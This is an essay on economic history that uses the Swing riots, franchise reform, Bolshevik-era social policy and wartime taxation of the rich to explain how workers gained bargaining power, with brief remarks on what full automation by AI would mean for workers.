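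In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers and farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines, then compared these with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

Comparing riots in parishes with and without threshing machines could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but they had not seen more unrest before 1830, so older local grievances are unlikely to explain the result.

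The soil method implies that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally because the average parish had 0.3 riots. Newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others. The study is much better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many riots they caused.

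In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where labourers could leave for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, but the findings fit the experience of English harvest workers after the Black Death, who also did best when they could go elsewhere.

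### Why workers' position improved

New kinds of work were one reason the value of labour rose. Railways, for example, needed drivers, signalmen and clerks. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, but these tasks may have begun to matter earlier. Crafts cites figures showing that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% to 15.4% of all families.

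In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) describes how early mills replaced artisans with unskilled workers, whereas electricity and mass production around 1900 made employers most dependent on semi-skilled and skilled workers. This was not true everywhere, since assembly lines also broke some crafts into simple motions that anyone could learn. But workers who took longer to train were more expensive to replace.

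Cities also helped workers, although living conditions were grim. Acemoglu and Johnson mention parts of Manchester where 33 toilets served more than 7,000 people. But a Manchester mill worker had other employers within walking distance, which improved her outside option, and she had thousands of neighbours with the same complaints.

The law was slower to change. Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and 1800. It repealed the ban in 1824 but did not give unions secure legal status or protect peaceful strikes until the 1870s. In 1875 it stopped employers from having workers prosecuted for leaving a job.

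Wages had been rising for about thirty years before unions became legal, so legal unions cannot have started the rise. They may have strengthened it, since real wages grew by 1.6% a year between 1860 and 1900 while output per worker grew by only 1.0%. Cheap American grain also helped raise real wages. But Allen reproduces most of the rise in a model without unions, voters or imported grain, which suggests that investment caused most of it.

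### Why employers might pay for schools

Oded Galor and Omer Moav, in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), argue that industrialists came to support public schooling out of self-interest. Early factories had little use for educated workers, and literacy and schooling rose little during the industrial revolution. As production became more complicated, machinery became more profitable when the workers running it could read, measure and calculate. Most working families could not afford much schooling, and no bank would lend to them against a child's future wages. An employer who paid for the schooling might lose the trained worker to a competitor. Tax-funded schools solved both problems.

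If Galor and Moav are right, owners shared some of their gains without being threatened. Their evidence comes from votes on the Education Act of 1902, which put local councils in charge of state schools in England and Wales and let them fund secondary education. Members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to vote for it.

The vote doesn't clearly test the economic argument. The Act also gave local tax money to church schools, and many Nonconformist Protestants opposed it for that reason. And because many working men could vote by 1902, a member of Parliament from a district with many skilled workers might have been trying to please those workers rather than their employers. The economic argument is still plausible, and it implies that employers would have less reason to pay for schools if machines could supply the skill.

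### The power to stop work

A strike puts pressure on an employer only while the work stays undone, and coal miners were unusually well placed to keep it undone. In 1913 there were about 1.1 million of them, roughly one British worker in twenty. Nearly every factory, locomotive, steamship and gasworks ran on coal, so when the miners stopped, many other workers soon had to stop too. Railway workers had similar power with smaller numbers, because most coal and much else travelled by rail, and a line could not run without its signalmen.

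Mine owners had once been able to replace their miners. In 1844 owners in Durham and Northumberland defeated a long strike by evicting families from company houses and bringing in workers from elsewhere. An 1887 law made replacing miners harder by barring people with less than two years' experience from working alone at the coal face. Once miners in most districts belonged to the same federation, owners also had fewer places to find experienced substitutes. Nor could they move a mine to a town with cheaper labour, as mill owners could move a mill.

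A national railway strike in August 1911 ended after two days, when ministers got the railway companies to deal with union leaders, whom most of the companies had refused to meet. The following year about a million miners went on strike for some five weeks, and Parliament passed a law providing for minimum wages in the mines.

Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' power depended as much on the route coal took as on the number of miners. Coal passed through a few pits, railway lines and docks, where small groups could block it. Oil needed fewer workers and was easier to reroute. Even coal workers' power had limits. In 1926 the miners stayed out for about seven months and lost, because the government had prepared emergency transport and imported coal replaced some of the lost output.

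### Whether machines always raise wages in the end

Machines eventually raised wages in Britain, but it took a long time. The delay matters because a common answer to worries about AI is that machines have always raised wages in the end. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840, which is longer than a working life, and flat again in Britain and the United States after the 1970s. On Clark's figures, the average worker waited much less time. But no historian disputes that the handloom weavers fared badly, and most who learned the trade in 1805 would have been dead or too old to work by the time wages rose generally.

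The industrial revolution was also slow. In 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers, and steam power added just 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Crafts concludes that the period is a poor precedent for a sudden shock from labour-saving technology. A faster change would give people less time to find other work. But it might be better for wages than a slow one, because in the task account a machine that saves a lot of money benefits the remaining workers more than one that saves a little.

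The recovery depended on work that machines could not do. Cheap yarn enriched weavers only while people still wove by hand. Investment raised wages because new equipment needed people to run it, and the railways employed signalmen because no machine could do their job. If an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a new employee, firms could give it the task from the start, and the reinstatement effect would be weak or absent. Full automation would leave no tasks that required people. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that nobody would want labour if machines could do everything it did.

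## How the threat of revolution led elites to share power

People with little bargaining power at work may still have power over an elite if they can threaten to overthrow it, because owners can lose everything in a revolution but only some of their income in a strike. Many economists and political scientists think this threat is why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote.

The elites knew that sharing power put their wealth at risk. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) quotes Lord Elcho, an opponent of reform in the British Parliament of the 1860s, who warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Parliament still extended the franchise in 1867.

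### Why a promise is not enough

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a small rich elite rules a poor majority. Without their notation, it works like this.

1. The elite receives a share *r* of national income and sets the taxes.
2. In some years, perhaps after a lost war or in a slump, the poor are able to revolt. In other years a revolt would be hopeless.
3. A revolt in a dangerous year always succeeds. The poor take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a share *d* of national income.
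4. The poor therefore gain from revolt if *r* is greater than *d*.

Suppose national income is 100, the rich receive 50 and a revolt would destroy 30. Revolting would raise the income of the poor from 50 to 70 and leave the rich with nothing. If a revolt would destroy 60, the poor would get 40, so they would be better off not revolting.

The elite acts first and can try to buy the poor off. Suppose it taxes all income at 50% and divides the money equally among everyone. Each poor person pays 25 and gets back almost 50, because there are so few rich people to share the money with. This raises a poor person's income from 50 to about 75. The elite cannot offer more, because at higher tax rates people would switch to work that tax collectors cannot reach, such as growing their own food.

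The poor would be better off with an income of 75 every year than with the 70 they would get by revolting. But they have no reason to believe the elite will keep paying once the danger of revolution has passed. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later have reason to break it.

The table shows what temporary payments are worth if the elite pays the full 25 in dangerous years and nothing in safe ones, assuming the poor care about future years as much as the present one.

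| How often revolt is possible | Poor's average income with temporary payments | After a revolt | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | 52.5 | 70 | 75 |
| 5 years in 10 | 62.5 | 70 | 75 |
| 9 years in 10 | 72.5 | 70 | 75 |

If *T* is the largest possible payment as a share of national income, temporary payments prevent a revolt only when the share of dangerous years is at least (*r* − *d*)/*T*. In this example, that threshold is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. If dangerous years are less common than that, the elite has to give the poor the vote. The poor then set the tax rate in both safe and dangerous years, and the rich keep 25 instead of losing everything.

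In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote. If workers can threaten revolt in most years, the elite expects to pay them in most years, so workers can believe its promises and the elite can stay in power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance in the 1880s without becoming a democracy. Germany is an imperfect example, because men over 25 could vote in national elections from 1871. But the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

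Giving the poor the vote does not always prevent revolution either. If a revolt destroyed only 20, the poor could take the remaining 80, which is more than democracy offers them.

The model makes two generous assumptions: that rebels can deny a share of the gains to anyone who stayed at home, so nobody leaves the fighting to others, and that an elite cannot take the vote back. The second failed in France, where men gained the vote in 1848 but an 1850 law took it away from 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

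In the model, the poor have power because of what they could seize in a revolution and how little they would destroy in seizing it, whether or not they are useful at work.

### What elites feared and what voters got

British and Swedish politicians often spoke as if they were sharing power to prevent revolution, as the model predicts. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 Reform Act, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, during an economic slump, came a year before the second large extension of the vote. Swedish Conservatives accepted full democracy in late 1918, when workers were protesting at home and revolutions had broken out in Russia and Germany.

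Speeches like Grey's are weak evidence, since a reformer has good reason to exaggerate the danger of revolution to reluctant colleagues. The timing of the reforms is more persuasive, though the end of the First World War could explain those of 1918 equally well.

The model also implies that governments will redistribute more once the poor can vote. In Britain the clearest change was in schooling, where the enrolment of ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to almost 100% by 1900. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War accounts for much of that increase.

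Acemoglu and Robinson also cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). In England and Wales, it rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Other historians dispute these figures, and wealth in Britain remained highly concentrated until the First World War. The vote seems to have given working-class families schooling long before property.

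### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The Swing riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines, allow a test of whether fear of revolution changed votes, because most took place between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier election results, patronage and local employment, they found that each extra riot raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. The Whigs' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would explain about a third of the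 increase, and Aidt and Franck's own estimate of about half seems high.

Riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which suggests that they did not simply break out in places that already favoured the Whigs. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831, so voters were apparently reacting to nearby violence. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also estimated their effect using each constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks. These estimates are larger, and could explain all of the Whigs' gain.

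Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that these larger estimates are misleading because the effect of riots varied from place to place. In the online appendix, he finds a clear effect only in dairy-farming areas, although the riots were concentrated in grain-growing areas. He estimates that riots could have changed the winner of about 23 seats, or 46 if riots up to 50 km away are counted. Moving 46 seats to the other side would have cut the government's majority by 92 votes, slightly less than its average margin of 96.5 in votes on reform.

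The bill would probably have passed the House of Commons without the riots, but it might have failed in the House of Lords. The Lords rejected it in the autumn of 1831 and gave way in June 1832, after riots in the cities and a promise from the king to create enough new lords to pass it. A government with a tiny majority would have found it harder to get that promise.

Members of Parliament seem to have cared less about rural riots than voters did. In March 1831, before the second election, the Commons had approved an earlier version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared the members who voted for and against it. Petitions and peaceful meetings in a member's constituency influenced his vote more than urban violence did, and rural riots had no detectable effect. Self-interest also mattered, since members from counties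 that stood to gain seats were more likely to vote yes. Most members did not live in the places they represented, which may explain why rural riots there had so little influence on them.

The bigger difficulty is that the rioters did not get the vote. The 1832 Act gave the vote to people who owned or rented property above a certain value, and raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not give them a credible promise. Aidt and Franck suggest that a limited reform could still reduce the threat of revolution by separating radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. If so, labourers' violence helped shopkeepers and tenant farmers get the vote.

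### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions abroad to measure how much elites feared revolution in their own countries. A revolution in a neighbouring country can encourage local radicals and persuade the local elite that it is in more danger than it thought. In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites extend the franchise when repression is difficult, and use force when repression is easy or when they would lose a great deal under democracy.

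Their data cover European countries from 1820 to 1938. One more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It also raised the odds of a franchise reform by 75%, for example from a 4% chance in a given year to about 7%.

These results hold when Aidt and Jensen control for income, education, inequality, war and other influences. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the link was stronger between countries that were close together or had similar languages. But hope can spread between such countries in the same way as fear. News from Paris in 1848 frightened some members of the Belgian or German elite and may have persuaded others to support reform, and researchers cannot separate these reactions by counting revolutions.

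### What the Bolshevik revolution won for workers elsewhere

The evidence about what elites were thinking is better for the period after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) studies social policy in countries that stayed capitalist. In January 1919, Leon Trotsky invited radical workers' groups from abroad to help found the Communist International, or Comintern, an organisation for spreading revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen treat an invitation as a sign that a country's elite faced a serious threat, because the Bolsheviks invited only groups they considered truly revolutionary.

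Countries whose groups received invitations cut working hours more over the following years. They also gave industrial workers broader rights to unemployment and sickness benefits. The difference in working hours was still visible at the end of the Cold War.

The threat of revolution led Norway's elites to accept labour and electoral reforms. Parliament rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915, but passed it in 1919, the year the Norwegian Labour Party joined the Comintern. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, by Rasmussen and Knutsen, quotes the head of the main employers' federation, who admitted that employers would previously have fought the demand with everything they had. The Conservative politician Fredrik Stang described the choice as "electoral reform or revolution and civil war". Norway then changed its electoral system, which had given socialists far fewer seats than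 their share of the vote warranted.

Norwegian workers were right to want laws rather than promises. Rasmussen and Knutsen found that when the fear of revolution faded in 1923–24, the reforms already in force lasted, but the government never carried out the ones it had only promised. Parliament passed an old-age pension law in 1923, which a Conservative minister defended as "policy aimed at the preservation of society", but it never took effect. Norway had no national old-age pension until 1936.

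Nearly all Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, so the reforms also show that fear of revolution could still lead elites to make concessions after workers had the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not account for this, because in it the poor majority gets what it wants as soon as it can vote.

Around 1919, socialist parties also entered several governments, and the new International Labour Organization promoted the eight-hour day. Countries with strong radical movements might also have won shorter hours through strikes alone. Rasmussen and Knutsen's results hold when they control for the strength of social democratic movements, economic growth and experience of war, and Norway had been neutral in the First World War. The statements by Norwegian employers and ministers are the most convincing evidence, because these people were explaining why they had given up positions they had long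 defended.

### Other reasons to extend the vote

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of an elite stood to gain from a wider franchise, because a small electorate encourages politicians to buy support with favours. A politician with £1,000 to spend can give 100 voters £10 each. With 10,000 voters he can give them only 10p each, and would do better to build a sewer that benefits them all. Members of the elite who received few favours and wanted clean water would therefore support reform. This helps explain why Victorian cities spent so much on public health, but it fits the debates of the 1860s less well, since most members of Parliament disliked the idea of more voters.

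The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels emphasise a different fear, that the government would take people's property. As industry grew, manufacturers and merchants became rich but gained little control over the state, which landowners still ran. The newly rich wanted representation to protect their property rather than to tax anyone. This explains 1832 better than Acemoglu and Robinson's account does, because the Reform Act gave seats to industrial cities and votes to people with property. It does less to explain later reforms that extended the vote to poorer people who owned no property. In 1848, French middle-class republicans opposed votes for all men until Parisian workers forced them to agree.

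Competition between parties best explains who passed each reform. In 1866 a Liberal government proposed a bill to extend the vote modestly, but Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated it. A minority Conservative government then took office, and in 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, its leader in the Commons, passed a more radical bill with Liberal votes. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb saw this as a bid for party advantage.

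The Conservatives lost the 1868 election, so if Disraeli extended the vote to win grateful supporters, he failed. His reform also increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and wanted to control the details. Disraeli, for instance, limited the number of seats that moved from the counties to the towns. From 1859 to 1865, when there was less agitation, the leaders of the two parties cooperated to keep the franchise off the agenda, which supports this view.

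The threat of revolution explains women's suffrage less well than it explains other extensions of the vote. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they were never likely to overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mainly to changing attitudes, and argue that it met less resistance because it did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. Attitudes alone do not explain why French women did not win the vote until 1944. The political scientist Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that women won the vote when they had a strong movement and when a party facing close competition expected to gain from their support.

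Women's votes also changed what governments did. The economist Grant Miller found that American states spent more on public health soon after women gained the vote, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15%.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not especially democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test, since the crowds that frightened nineteenth-century governments were mostly unarmed. Fear probably mattered most in making governments consider reform and in overcoming the last resistance in 1918. It explains less well which groups got the vote, and when.

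### What revolutions did to inequality

Scheidel lists violent revolution as a cause of levelling. The French, Russian and Chinese revolutions all took property from the old elites, but none gave workers lasting power over the new elites.

The French Revolution reduced inequality the least. After 1789, revolutionary governments abolished the dues that peasants owed their lords and sold the land of the Catholic Church, which may have owned a tenth of the country. Many of the buyers were already well off. The historian Georges Lefebvre found that in the northern department of Nord, peasants' share of the land rose from 30% to 42% by 1802, while middle-class owners' share rose from 16% to 28%. Revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death in 1793–94, and civil war in the western region of the Vendée killed perhaps 200,000 more. Yet the richest tenth owned most French wealth throughout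 the nineteenth century.

French wage earners lost some of their power. A 1791 law banned workers' associations and strikes. From 1803, workers had to carry a booklet that employers could use to control whether they changed jobs. Strikes remained illegal until 1864 and unions until 1884.

Russia's revolution levelled incomes far more. In *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2018), Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest tenth received a little under half of national income in 1905 and 20 to 25% for most of the Soviet period. These figures exclude officials' privileges, such as better housing and special shops, so they understate inequality in living standards. The civil war killed several million people, mostly through hunger and disease. The famine that followed the seizure of peasants' farms and grain killed at least five million more in 1932–33, and the secret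 police executed about 680,000 people in 1937–38.

Industrial workers tended to vote for the Bolsheviks in the election of November 1917, according to Markevich and Castaneda Dower's *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution*. But most Russians were peasants, and the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote. They closed the elected assembly after a single meeting and went on to rule without opposition parties or independent unions. From 1940 to 1956 a worker could go to prison for leaving a job without permission, a restriction similar to those in medieval England. Until the 1970s, most people on collective farms had no right to the passport they needed to settle in a town.

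In China, the Communists gave more than 40% of the country's farmland to poorer peasants between the late 1940s and early 1950s. The people who died in the process were mainly landlords and their relatives, and estimates of their number vary widely, though many are between one and two million. By the end of 1956, the government had moved nearly all of this land into collective farms. A famine caused largely by government policy killed between 15 and 45 million people in 1959–61.

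Inequality came back in both countries. In Russia the richest tenth's share of income returned to its 1905 level within a few years of the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991. In China, where the Communist Party never lost power, the richest tenth's share rose from 27% in 1978 to 41% in 2015, according to Piketty, Li Yang and Zucman. The poorer half's share fell from 27% to 15% over the same period, but total income grew so much that this half ended up about five times better off. Chinese workers still have no independent unions, and the government removed the right to strike from the constitution in 1982.

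The Bolshevik revolution may therefore have given workers more power in Norway than in Russia. Norwegian workers gained less equality than Russian workers, but they kept their unions and could vote against the government.

Fear of revolution could also lead elites to redistribute wealth without giving workers power. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how South Korea redistributed half of its farmland, and Taiwan about a quarter, around 1950, when both governments feared that communism would spread from China. Both countries stayed fairly equal, but neither became a lasting democracy until the late 1980s or 1990s, and until then their governments kept unions weak. Land is harder to take back than a yearly payment, so these governments could make a believable concession without giving up power.

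## How mass armies led to higher taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed ordinary people as soldiers. During the two world wars they conscripted tens of millions of men, taxed the rich more heavily than ever before, and in several countries gave more people the vote. The fighting also destroyed wealth directly, and that damage has to be separated from the effects of government policy.

### How the wars reduced large fortunes

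Physical destruction explains only part of the loss. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty estimates that national wealth in Britain, France and Germany fell by about four years' national income between 1913 and 1950. Destruction accounted for about a year and a half's income in Germany, nearly a year's in France and less than a tenth of a year's in Britain. Madsen's revisions suggest that Piketty's starting figure for Britain may well be too high, but even a fall of one or two years' income would be many times what German bombing destroyed there.

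Foreign assets were a bigger loss for Britain and France. In 1913 British investors owned assets abroad worth nearly two years of Britain's national income, and French investors owned more than one year's worth. Both countries sold many of these assets to pay for the wars. French savers had also lent heavily to the Russian tsar, and the Bolsheviks refused to repay them.

Inflation ruined people who had lent money at home. Prices rose about threefold in Britain between 1913 and 1950, but about a hundredfold in France. A French family that lent its government 100,000 francs in 1913 and was repaid in 1950 could then buy only what 1,000 francs had bought in 1913. In Germany, the hyperinflation of 1923 made war bonds worthless. Small savers lost their money too, so inflation did more to destroy wealth than to reduce inequality.

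Rent controls moved income from landlords to tenants. Britain capped the rents of working-class homes in 1915, after rent strikes in Glasgow, and France let soldiers' families postpone their rent from 1914. When other prices rose and rents did not, a block of flats brought in less and sold for less.

Japan experienced most of these shocks at once. Iacono's *Book Review* of Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* describes how state control of Japanese industry cut income from capital while inflation eroded the rest. Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the top 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. The American occupation then broke up the family-owned conglomerates and made landlords sell land to their tenants. Japanese workers did little to cause these changes, and until 1945 they had almost no power to do so.

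The United States lost hardly any buildings or factories, yet the top 1%'s share of income fell there too, from about 16% in 1940 to about 11% in 1945. These figures are for income before tax, so the main causes were probably full employment and wartime controls on pay. Taxes reduced the top 1%'s share further.

### How much more the rich paid

Before 1914, no country's top rate of income tax was above 10% and no inheritance tax was above 15%, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve said in the Stanford News article *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. He and David Stasavage collected the top rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. The top rate of income tax applies only to income in the highest band, so the average rate on a person's whole income is lower.

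Scheve and Stasavage compared countries that mobilised for mass war with countries that did not. In an earlier project, described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*, they counted a country as mobilised if it was at war and had at least 2% of its population in the military. Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their book, reports that the average top rate of income tax rose from 4% to 63% between 1913 and 1920 in countries that mobilised, and from 10% to 17% in the others. The 63% may be too high, because a chart in Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015) shows an average of no more than 50% for mobilised countries, but the gap is very large on either figure. The American top rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918.

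Since 1816, mass war has been associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top income tax rate, while giving all men the vote has had no clear effect. The estimated rise from mass war is smaller than the jump around 1918, partly because countries that stayed out of the Second World War also raised their rates steeply.

Inheritance taxes followed the same pattern. Governments had collected them for centuries with little bureaucracy, so it is unlikely that they had simply been unable to tax the rich before. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, again found strong evidence that mass war raised these taxes between 1816 and 2000, and little evidence that extending the franchise did. In Britain the top rate of estate duty rose from 15% in 1913 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949.

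Most people paid more tax in wartime, but the rich paid far more. The table shows the estimated share of income that British people paid in all taxes, including those on goods such as tobacco and sugar. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce these estimates, which are from 1943.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £500 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 18.4% |
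| £2,000 | 4.9% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 40.5% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

A family that owned £1 million and earned 5% a year on it would have had an income of £50,000. In 1913 it would have kept about £45,800 of that after tax, enough to live in luxury and still add to its fortune. It would have kept about £21,700 in 1937 and about £4,700 in 1941. A family with a large house and servants could hardly live on the 1941 amount without selling assets. When the owner died, estate duty took a large part of the remaining fortune.

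Scheve and Stasavage also found that high top tax rates tended to come before falls in inequality, but that high inequality did not lead to higher tax rates. Scheve is cautious about the first finding because whatever led a government to raise taxes may have reduced inequality in other ways.

### Why conscription made these taxes seem fair

Scheve and Stasavage's *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* attributes the wartime taxes to a change in what people thought was fair. In peacetime, some people think everyone should pay the same rate, while others think the rich should pay a higher one because they will miss the money less. Neither side usually persuades the other, so taxes on the rich have tended to be fairly low.

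Mass war gave supporters of high taxes on the rich a better argument. The state was forcing men to risk their lives, while factory owners kept their property and made large profits from war orders. Supporters could argue that taxing the rich would compensate for this unequal treatment. Even someone who believed in the same tax rate for everyone could accept that argument, because the state had already stopped treating people equally.

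Politicians talked this way. David Lloyd George, then Britain's chancellor, said in 1914 that with millions offering to fight, those who had to stay at home would not "grudge a fair share" of what they owned. Scheve and Stasavage classified speeches on income tax in the British Parliament by their main argument. Hemel reports that, among speeches about fairness, less than 6% appealed to compensation before the war and 62% did once it had begun.

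The timing of Canada's income tax also suggests a link with conscription. In the first years of the war, the government relied on volunteers and paid for the fighting with borrowing, tariffs and taxes on goods. In April 1917 the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and ministers introduced an income tax in July.

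If fairness matters, mass war should raise taxes on the rich most where voters can punish a government that ignores them. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's calculations, mobilisation raised the top rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In another, which accounts for each country's previous tax rate, the difference is too small to be sure of. Nazi Germany, which had no competitive elections, mobilised on an enormous scale, but its top rate was about 65%, while Britain's reached 97.5% and America's 94%.

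### Fairness or bargaining power

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, doubts that better arguments won these taxes. He points out that if young men are risking their lives, everyone who stays at home owes them something, not just the rich. He suggests that the poor and the middle class gained because they had what the state most needed, young men fit to fight. On this view, the state taxed the rich in wartime in exchange for soldiers, much as landowners paid high harvest wages to get reapers after the Black Death.

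Conscripts can't bargain as ordinary workers do, because they can be imprisoned or even executed for refusing to serve. But governments knew that an army that wouldn't fight was useless. When many French divisions refused to attack in 1917, their new commander, Philippe Pétain, had some of the mutineers shot, but he also stopped the offensives and gave the men better food and more leave. In Russia, soldiers who refused to fire on crowds helped bring down the tsar.

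Governments may also have taxed the rich more because they needed the money. Scheve and Stasavage argue that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Comparing countries cannot separate the effect of conscription from that of financial need, because the countries that conscripted the most men also tended to borrow the most.

Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, avoids this problem by comparing places within one country. Every British constituency faced the same national debt after 1918, but some had lost many more men than others. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers and calculated the share of conscripts who had died in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in this death rate, left-wing parties gained 0.47 points of the vote in the elections from 1918 to 1935. A typical difference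 in death rates was about 3 points, which implies a difference of about 1.4 points in the left's share of the vote. Tchaouchev calculates that an increase of that size in every constituency would have given the left another 91 seats over the period, or about 13 per general election.

Members of Parliament from places with more war dead were also more likely to support progressive taxes, which take a larger share of higher incomes. Across the 424 parliamentary votes Tchaouchev used, the link was strongest among Conservatives, who normally opposed such taxes. The result fits the fairness argument better than Hemel's alternative, because by then the government no longer needed the men but did need their families' votes. Tchaouchev accepts that war debts probably also mattered. Other researchers have found that in Germany, war deaths helped the extreme right.

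Two studies explain why some countries that fought taxed the rich less than others. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that tax rates on the rich rose much less in countries that had suffered heavy damage. Governments there wanted owners to rebuild, and high taxes would have left them less money to do so. West Germany is his main example, although in 1952 it imposed a levy of half of people's surviving wealth, payable over up to 30 years, to help refugees and those who had lost their homes. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue instead that the rich resist wartime taxes because they expect the war to cost them part of their wealth, and that taxes rise only when elites lack the resources to stop them.

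These explanations make opposite predictions about taxes on the rich in a bombed country, because destruction leaves the rich with less to spend on politics but also gives the government a reason to spare them. Britain and the United States taxed the rich at least as heavily as France did after the First World War, although France suffered far more damage. This supports Haffert's explanation, and it also means that the rich tended to lose their wealth to either destruction or taxation.

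### Why armies grew and then shrank

Before railways, no state could have kept an army of millions in the field, because it could not have transported enough food and ammunition. Armies mostly lived off the land they marched through, and Napoleon's moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways removed this limit on army size, and that the telegraph let generals command such large forces.

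The data cover thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The last two columns of the table are averages for years when a great power was at war.

| Century | Share of years spent at war | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 65% | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 60% | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 25% | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 23% | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found that wartime forces were larger by about 2 million men, or 2.1% of the population, after 1859, when France became the first country to make serious military use of railways. They found no general increase in the size of armies after 1789, although many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government called on the whole nation to fight. Countries with more railway track also mobilised more of their people. A state planning a war might have built more railways for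 that purpose, but earlier research had found that governments expecting war usually took control of existing lines instead.

Very large armies made it hard to exempt the middle class from service. Until 1872, France let men pay a substitute to serve for them. Austria adopted universal conscription with no right to buy an exemption in 1868, followed by Russia in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917.

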